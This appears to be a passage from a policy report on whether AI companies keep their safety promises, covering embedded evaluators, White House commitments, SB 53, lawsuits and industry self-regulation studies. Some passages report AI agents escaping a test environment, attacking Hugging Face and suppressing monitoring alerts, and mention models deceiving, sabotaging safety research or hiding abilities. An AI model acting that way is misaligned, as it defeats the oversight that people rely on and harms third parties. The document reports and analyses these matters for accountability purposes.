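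Delaying a report can be harmless or very damaging, depending on the finding. If an evaluator discovers a way around a safeguard, the company needs time to fix the safeguard before attackers read the report. But if the evaluator concludes that a model is unsafe, the warning would be much less useful after the launch.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei supported his proposal by pointing to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and Anthropic has likened METR's team to resident bank examiners. Someone who works in the office every day can notice that a safety check listed in the policy did not happen, which an annual visitor might miss because they see what the company has prepared.

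However, bank examiners work inside banks because the law requires it. They are entitled to see the bank's records, and their regulator can fine the bank, order changes or remove its executives. The bank cannot dismiss them over a critical report. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If its staff found a training run going ahead without a required safeguard, they could complain to managers and write about it, but they could not stop the run. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

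METR has one advantage over a bank examiner because it publishes its findings. Examiners' reports are normally confidential, and the public relies on the regulator to act on them. But publishing is METR's main way to put pressure on a company, so a redaction weakens METR more than secrecy weakens an examiner, who can still force the bank to change. On Arnstein's ladder, the arrangement is still consultation, because Anthropic makes every decision. METR is nonetheless in a stronger position than OpenAI's expert council, which has no stated right to publish its advice.

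Many American banks pay fees that fund their own supervisors, but those fees are compulsory, so a bank cannot withhold them when it dislikes a finding, whereas Anthropic pays Accenture voluntarily. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company conceded when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. It has since written that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, a standard that a firm it pays will find hard to meet.

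### Whether evaluators can afford to be critical

METR avoids the problem of being paid by the companies it evaluates. It is funded mainly by donations, accepts none from employees of the leading AI companies, and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. But it needs the companies' cooperation to do this kind of work. An evaluator that expects to ask for access again next year has a reason to soften criticism or postpone an awkward subject, and readers would not know it had done so.

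Personal ties could have the same effect. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have to withdraw. Gyges also suspects Anthropic of trying to evade real oversight, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Few people understand these systems well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people already know each other.

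Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests some independence, but it may still be hard for Goodfire to report impartially on a possible buyer.

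METR's record is the best evidence against these doubts. Its critical review of Anthropic's risk report in May also disclosed that Anthropic had made the embarrassing error of counting a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey. METR wrote a second review to cover the corrections it expected, but it kept the original public and told readers to consult the original. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after an outside test in 2026 found gaps in it.

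The evaluators have also negotiated some protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Because METR can publish, Anthropic could not easily remove it unnoticed. Anthropic would be dismissing a team whose criticisms were already public, and its new shareholders might ask why. Google's outside council, by contrast, had not yet met when Google closed it in 2019, so it had done no work that anyone would miss.

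Still, METR's criticisms have not yet stopped Anthropic from releasing a product. In both reviews, METR faulted the company's reasoning or wording but agreed that the risk was low. A harder case would be if an evaluator judged a model too dangerous a week before its planned release, when the company had a lot of money at stake and the right to withdraw the evaluator's access.

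## Promises to the White House, and promises the law can enforce

Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can make either company keep its evaluators. The promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 had the same weakness, although a promise to a government sounds weightier than one in a blog post. Seven companies signed in July of that year, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They agreed to:

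1. attack their own models to find dangerous flaws, with help from outside experts (this is called red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do;
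7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about the technology.

The White House announced that the companies had "chosen to undertake" these commitments immediately. It set no penalty for breaking them and no procedure for checking compliance.

### How researchers scored the companies

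Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first comprehensive check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording, and scored all 16 companies on all 30. They used only documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so leaks and news stories could not affect a score. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

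The seventh commitment, on risks to society, shows how much interpretation this took. The companies promised to empower trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advance AI safety research, advance privacy, protect children, and work proactively to manage AI's risks. The researchers wrote one indicator for each of the first four promises and none for the last. They also decided that, to earn a yes on the first indicator, a company had to identify its trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

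Only Google and Inflection earned the point for trust and safety teams, because they had described how safety staff took part in reviews before a launch or could block malicious users. Google also earned the other three points, so it scored 100% on the commitment. Anthropic scored 50%, with credit for safety research and child protection but not for privacy or its trust and safety team. Meta earned the child protection point by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing. They questioned whether commitments this vague were meaningful.

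### What the scores can and cannot show

The companies scored an average of 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. The paper's results section gives 23%, but only because it lists Palantir with full marks, while elsewhere the paper gives Palantir zero. The overall average is about 53% either way. Even 23% is low for such an important commitment, since safeguards on a company's own servers don't apply to a stolen copy of the model.

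A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the sixth commitment required the companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent security might have said nothing about it. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each described some of their precautions, so total silence was probably not necessary. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for keeping a web page that matched each of its commitments to what it had done.

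High scores need to be interpreted as carefully as low ones. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would almost certainly have done so anyway to sell them. The average for marking AI-generated media was 92%, but half of the companies passed automatically because they made no models that produced sound or images. The other eight averaged 84%.

The scores also do not measure how much the commitments changed what companies did. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September 2023. The researchers thought it more likely that the first signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better than that these companies worked harder to keep their word. If so, the White House had mostly written down what the leading companies were already doing. Checking this would require knowing what each company did before it signed,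 and the researchers recommended that future commitments require companies to report what they changed.

The study gives some indication of how far the companies engaged with outsiders. Half could show that they had used outside experts to attack their models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would have counted only as informing on Arnstein's ladder.

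### Newer scorecards

The companies have since replaced the models in that study, and President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that his predecessor had issued alongside the commitments. The nearest recent equivalent is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants tighter control of advanced AI. It covers nine companies, only some of which signed the White House commitments. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, partly by sending the companies a survey, and seven experts graded each company in six areas.

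None of the companies did better than a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

OpenAI got 83% from Wang and colleagues and a C from the Index panel, but the two asked different questions. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had published evidence of a step in the right direction, while the panel asked whether its efforts were good enough. The companies also look better on disclosure. In the Future of Life Institute's grades by area, the best grade for sharing information was a B+, while the best for existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people, was a D+.

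The Index's experts chose their own weights, and the institute publishes only the average of their grades, so a reader cannot work out why a company got a C rather than a B. The written findings are more useful. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached a danger line, and called this a "moving goalpost". They also judged public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI to be "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

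Those findings are also relevant to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including the four just named, signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised that by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a framework for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

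A promise to publish a document by a given meeting is easy to check, and several signatories kept it. Z.ai and Mistral did not, even with an extra year. The Index reported in 2026 that Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu, still had no published framework, and it told Mistral to publish a full one. The companies that did publish have a worse record on their promise to hold back dangerous models, if the reviewers are right about the pause pledges. But the Index does not grade the Seoul commitments directly, and a company could argue that its new conditions for pausing are consistent with limits it was always free to set.

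Scorecards can help a company's critics. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older ranking, which scores technology and telecommunications companies on how they respect users' rights. Its author interviewed companies and civil society groups and found that the ranking helped campaigners because it was easy to read and quote. But a bad grade places no legal obligation on a company. A broken promise has legal consequences only if someone can take the company to court over it.

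### Puffery and the Hewlett-Packard ruling

US law punishes some misleading statements by companies but dismisses many others as puffery, meaning claims so vague or boastful that no reasonable person would rely on them. A café can advertise the best coffee in the world without deceiving a customer who prefers the café next door. But if it advertises organic beans and serves ordinary ones, it has made a false claim that the customer can check and may well have paid more because of.

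Courts have treated claims about corporate ethics much like the claims about coffee. Mark Hurd, the chief executive and chairman of Hewlett-Packard, had publicly promoted the company's high standards of conduct. In 2010 he resigned after an internal investigation found that he had violated them. Shareholders led by a union pension fund sued for securities fraud, arguing that the company had misled them about its ethics. They had to show that the company had made a false statement and that it was material, meaning that it would have mattered to a reasonable investor.

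In January 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states, ruled against them on both points. The three judges unanimously held that a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational", so Hewlett-Packard's statements about its code were not "objectively verifiable" (The D&O Diary, 2017). A code describes how people should behave and does not assert that everybody does. According to Justia's case summary, *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (2017), the court would have found a misleading statement immaterial even if there had been one.

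The judges worried that the opposite rule would let shareholders turn almost any misconduct into securities fraud. If a company could be sued every time an executive breached its ethics code, a careful lawyer might advise it to adopt a code that promised as little as possible. The result is still uncomfortable. Companies promote their ethics because they hope investors, customers and recruits will think better of them, but when one of those people complains, the company can argue in its defense that no sensible person would have taken the words seriously.

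The ruling covers statements to investors, so Anthropic had little reason to care about it until the company began selling shares to the public in November 2026. Google and Microsoft have had public shareholders for decades.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects customers by enforcing a law against unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under its 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and if it is material, which here means likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC need not prove that the company intended to deceive. But it has its own version of the puffery rule, and generally does not pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers would not take seriously.

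The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order telling the company to stop, and breaking that order brings heavy penalties. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly making it public. Facebook settled, but the FTC later concluded that it had violated the resulting order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The original promise was about who could see particular information, so investigators could compare it with what Facebook's software did.

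In 2026 the commission turned to AI developers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the commission had demanded documents from both companies, as part of an inquiry begun that summer into possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be expensive and might force it to change how it designs its models.

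The FTC has demanded documents but has not announced that either company deceived anyone. The timing could look suspicious because Anthropic was in court against another part of the government, but the FTC treated OpenAI, which had signed the Pentagon's terms, the same way. The inquiry shows that the FTC thinks its existing power may cover what AI companies tell the public about safety. Misled users cannot sue under this law, so its force depends on which cases the FTC chooses to bring.

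### What SB 53 requires

California lets AI companies write many of their own safety rules and then obliges them to follow what they wrote. The law that does this is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, and it took effect in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), large AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risks". The term covers an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, if it happens in one of a few ways. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists them:

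- a model gives expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

The company's framework must describe how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it will do in that case, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, an area where many of the White House signatories could show nothing. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and describe the part that outsiders played, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. The law requires the company to disclose outside engagement but doesn't set a minimum, so the company could report that outsiders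 played no part.

Under SB 53, a company may change its framework, but if the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Even for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, one maximum fine would be 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent unless there are many violations.

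*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen co-authors, defends this arrangement, arguing that legislators who write detailed rules now may entrench bad ones, but that waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, and gives the state ways to check on them and gather evidence for later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report concedes that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Until it does, the state will rely on the companies more than it can check them.

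### The first alleged breach

About five weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. In early February 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, which means OpenAI thought it could help people do significant damage. The Midas Project pointed out that the framework called for special safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

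OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company considered the wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI wrote in that report that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the opinion of its internal Safety Advisory Group, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

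OpenAI's reading makes some technical sense, since a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But OpenAI announced this reading when it released the product that the reading permitted, which makes it hard to distinguish from an exception. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the meaning beforehand. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped a benchmark for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode campaigns for AI regulation, and its founder sat on the Index panel.

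The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no public ruling on the allegation since. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. In his summary, a company must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

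Even without a ruling, the episode differs from the disputes over Google's principles because the critics could quote a rule, name a product that met its condition, and ask to see the required safeguard. OpenAI had to respond with its own reading of the text and some evidence about the model, whereas Google could answer employees who accused it of ignoring them by saying that it had listened.

### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

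A much more serious failure in July 2026 exposed a gap in SB 53. Experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, but the law's disclosure rules did not apply, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to extend the law to models still in training. This could be an example of a company learning from a failure. An expert who spoke to Fortune suggested that OpenAI also had self-interested motives, since stricter rules could hold back competitors and the company needed to reassure regulators and investors after the attack.

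The request did not satisfy Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. By the end of September he had opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI, and on 16 November he sued the company. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face.

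In part of the case, Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight", but was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and had missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. A court can check an assurance of constant oversight against logs and staff schedules, and the assurance would be false for any night when nobody was watching.

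The nuisance claim does not depend on promises. A factory that leaks poisonous fumes into a town is a nuisance whatever it has promised, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's way of developing models endangers the public in a similar way. He wants a judge to order changes and to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he describes. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

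Those reports may count against OpenAI, because Bonta supports his case with the company's own disclosures, including its finding that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Such admissions are welcome, but a company that sees them quoted in a lawsuit may admit less next time. The usual answer is that concealment should carry a heavier penalty than candour, and Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. The allegations are still unproven, and it is unclear whether the court will treat the disclosures as a point in the company's favour. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. In one suit against the company, Florida's Attorney General relies on the state's law against deceptive practices and seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

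### Why a promise of humility escapes these laws

Anyone trying to enforce Google's 2018 promise of humility, engagement and willingness to adapt would have had some useful evidence. Two months after making the promise, Google was still hiding its censored Chinese search engine from most of its staff.

A shareholder who sued would have lost under the Hewlett-Packard ruling, because humility is an aspiration and a judge could not have measured whether Google had too little of it in August 2018. Engagement is slightly more concrete, but Google could have produced a list of town halls as evidence. The FTC would have had to explain how the sentence misled people into using a search engine or buying a phone, and few customers can have chosen either because they thought Google was humble. SB 53 did not exist then, and it would not have helped. It deals with catastrophic risks, and a promise in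 a company's framework to be humble does not name any step that the company could fail to take.

By comparison, Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had put off training its next models until January could be proved false if internal records later showed that the training was already running when he wrote. Investors could then argue that the statement was material, since the company's shares rose after it. If Anthropic had presented the delay as a way of managing catastrophic risk, the attorney general might also have a case under SB 53. An FTC case would be harder, because customers may not care when a model's training starts.

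The date and the detail would not bind Anthropic to wait, though. If it honestly planned to start in January, changed its mind in December and announced the change, it would probably have broken no law. Rules against deception punish a company for saying one thing while doing another, so a company can avoid punishment by withdrawing the promise first. Google's ban on weapons was about as specific as AI principles get, but Google had deleted it well before it signed the Pentagon agreement. SB 53 also lets a company change its framework before acting against it. Part of Calvin's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was that OpenAI could have updated its framework before the release but did not.

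A company could make its promise to listen legally enforceable. It could write in its SB 53 framework that it will show every planned change to a named outside panel 30 days in advance and publish the panel's response. If it then skipped the panel, it would have failed to follow its own framework, and the attorney general could seek a fine. Companies have no obvious commercial reason to do this, because the more specific a promise is, the easier it is to sue over, while a competitor that promises only to act responsibly runs almost no legal risk.

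SB 53 places a modest check on companies that weaken their frameworks, because they have to publish the change and their reasons for it. No such law required Google to do this in 2025.

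## Pledges in other industries compared with results

Courts and regulators will never examine most of what AI companies promise, so the companies can usually choose whether to keep those promises. The AI cases are too few and too recent to show how often companies with that choice keep their word. But other industries have made voluntary pledges for decades, and researchers have compared thousands of chemical plants whose owners did or did not join such a pledge.

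### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The Bhopal disaster damaged the reputation of every chemical company, including those with no connection to the plant. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that people thought it did not listen to the public. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

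*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how much the chemical industry's Responsible Care program left to its members. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices, and one code covered listening to the communities around a plant, but none set a target for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, either by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. It assessed its own progress each year, and its chief executive signed the form. A board member of the trade association that ran the program called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

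King and Lenox could test the programme because American law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants, about a third of which belonged to members, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Members were dirtier than their peers when the programme began, and they cleaned up no faster afterwards. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at about the same rate as before. In the simplest comparisons, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, but that test depends on the few companies that joined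 or left after 1990. Their results give no sign that the programme reduced emissions, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

The main weakness is the data on output. A plant that makes less will usually pollute less, whatever its owner has pledged, but King and Lenox had to estimate plants' size in earlier years partly from production ratios that the plants reported. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of a later study, note that a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter its ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

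### Why signatories are hard to compare with everyone else

Companies that sign a pledge differ from those that do not, a problem researchers call selection. The difference can hide the pledge's effect or make it appear to have one when it does not.

Suppose ten old plants each release 100 tonnes of pollution a year, ten modern plants each release 40, and signing a pledge cuts a plant's emissions by 10%. The owners of old plants have more to gain from a better reputation, so they sign for eight of their plants, while the owners of modern plants sign for only two. The plants covered by the pledge now release 79 tonnes on average, and the others release 52. Comparing these averages makes the pledge look like a failure, although it made every plant it covered cleaner.

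Suppose the pledge has no effect, and eight modern plants and two old ones sign it. The signatories average 52 tonnes and the others 88, so the pledge appears to have a large effect.

In this example, a researcher could compare old plants with other old plants. Real plants also differ in ways that nobody has recorded, such as how much their managers care about pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for reasons for a company to join Responsible Care that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. If Dow Chemical comes under pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for instance, it has more reason to join. If the company joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, although nothing has changed there.

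*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) applied this method to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Emissions across the sample were falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset roughly four years of reductions.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. In the earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee, members looked about 20% worse in a simple comparison. After the correction for selection, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5%, too small to distinguish from zero. The method also assumes that a company's plants do not learn from each other, so the estimate would be wrong if Dow used what it had learned in New Jersey to clean up in Louisiana. But neither version found that membership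 reduced average pollution.

A promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution. King and Lenox suggest that membership works like insurance, because a company that can point to a respected programme faces less pressure from neighbours and regulators and may then make less effort to cut pollution.

### What happened when outsiders began to check

The obvious remedy was to have someone outside the company check its progress. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that when Lenox presented the research again that year, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with "third-party verification". From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by independent auditors.

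Requiring third-party certification made little measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically significant effect on average emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant average effect on accidents. These results don't rule out a small benefit. The requirement also applied to all members at once, so anything else that affected members differently from non-members after 2005 could have distorted the comparison.

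The most likely explanation is that the auditors certified management systems rather than emissions, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in a preliminary draft of the emissions study. The auditors confirmed that a company had procedures for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress, but they did not require it to meet any level of emissions. A plant could pass with an easy goal if it recorded the goal properly and reviewed it every year. By 2002, government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so the auditors were partly checking things that companies already had to do.

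Certifying procedures may sometimes work. In two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also relies on outside auditors, certified plants cut their pollution more than others did. Those plants had chosen to seek certification, so selection may explain some of the difference there too, although the researchers tried to correct for it.

### Where self-regulation improved conduct

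Responsible Care did much better on safety, even before audits began. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) compared members' and non-members' plants in a sample of 2,963 between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

That estimate holds only if pressure on a company over pollution makes it likelier to join but does not otherwise affect accidents at its plants. A company under pressure may, however, become more careful about everything. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which still implies savings of $180 million a year.

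The same association ran the safety and pollution codes and had the same weak means of enforcing both. The codes probably differed in who bore the losses from failure. Accidents cost the US chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on people outside the plant. A manager who learned at an association meeting how to prevent a tank from rupturing therefore had good reason to use the advice, while advice on cutting legal emissions might only have raised costs.

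Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after the industry set up its self-regulatory body, an accident at one firm did less harm to other firms. If members were having fewer accidents, they had earned some of that protection.

In the American nuclear industry, self-regulation was backed by a government regulator. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had twice passed its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". His evidence is a detailed case study with no comparison group, and the industry was unusually well placed to regulate itself because it had few companies and regulation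 limited competition between them. But his conclusion fits King's later view, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes combine impartial evaluation with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government action.

### The Business Roundtable's promise to stakeholders

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. In it, 181 chief executives, including those of Apple and Amazon, committed their companies to delivering value to all their stakeholders, such as employees, customers, suppliers and local communities. Since 1997 the association had held that corporations exist principally to serve shareholders.

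A chief executive who meant to change whom the company serves would normally have to involve the board. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School found that the signatories had almost never sought their boards' approval. This could mean the executives thought they were describing what their companies already did, and it is hard to reconcile with a plan to do something new.

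In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) reviewed more than 600 documents from 128 public companies that had signed the statement. They found that 105 of these companies updated their governance guidelines within two years, but only nine changed the wording about the company's purpose. Fifty-seven kept language that put shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the first anniversary of the statement and kept a sentence about protecting the long-term interests of shareholders that mentioned no one else.

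Some shareholders tried to hold the companies to the statement by submitting more than 40 proposals about how 26 of them were implementing it. None of the companies accepted that signing required any changes, and most explicitly denied that it did.

Bebchuk and Tallarita did not compare signatories with other companies, and a company can raise wages without rewriting its guidelines. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) examined companies' conduct in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* They compared 141 signatories with 3,961 other public companies, giving more weight to those that resembled the signatories in size, profitability and other respects. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have broken federal rules in 2018 or 2020, and both labour and environmental violations were more common among them. The gap did not narrow after they signed.

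The 21-point gap shows what kind of companies signed, but doesn't measure how signing affected them. The lack of improvement is more relevant, but it covers only a short period. The main comparison used a single year after the statement, 2020, when the pandemic disrupted almost every business. Raghunandan and Rajgopal got similar results when they added 2021. Their data also recorded violations by the date of the penalty, so some of the conduct behind the later penalties may have preceded the statement.

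Rating agencies, however, scored the same signatories as friendlier to stakeholders than their peers, probably because such ratings depend heavily on how much a company discloses. Researchers who score AI companies from the companies' own publications also risk giving higher scores to those that disclose more.

### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

A pledge with a number and a deadline should be harder to evade. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, by Lu, Kim and Jiang, examines what happened to the targets of 1,041 companies that had promised to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020.

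| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 9% |
| No outcome found | 320 | 31% |

If every company in the last row had missed its target, the failure rate would be 39% instead of 9%. The airline Finnair did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when 2020 arrived. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair had set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

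Companies that missed their targets seldom publicized the failure. Lu and her colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies, and only 26 of those companies admitted in their reports that they had fallen short. None of the 88 issued a press release about it. The news media covered three of the failures, all of which the companies had admitted, and none of the targets that had disappeared. Investors did not react significantly to missed targets, and environmental ratings did not fall significantly.

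Lu (2025) reports, however, that the original announcements brought companies significantly better press coverage and higher environmental scores. The companies then faced no visible penalty when the targets ended. Such promises remain common. Jones (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, found that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of the targets were at risk.

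The study has no comparison group, so the 61% success rate does not show that targets reduce emissions. Some companies may have promised only what they already expected to achieve, and the pandemic probably helped others by cutting production and travel. The companies also reported their own outcomes.

### What transfers to AI companies

The clearest lesson for AI is to give a company little credit for signing a pledge. King and Lenox warned that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" because it makes careful and careless companies look alike. The first AI companies to sign the White House commitments may already have been doing much of what the commitments asked. If so, selection made the pledge look more effective than it was, whereas it had the opposite effect in the chemical industry.

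The contrast between accidents and emissions probably applies to AI too. AI companies would probably take the most care over failures that hurt them directly, such as the theft of a model that was very expensive to train. Promises that mainly protect other people, such as Palestinians whose calls a customer is recording or Americans whose location data an agency has bought, are more like the pollution code, so outsiders have more reason to check them.

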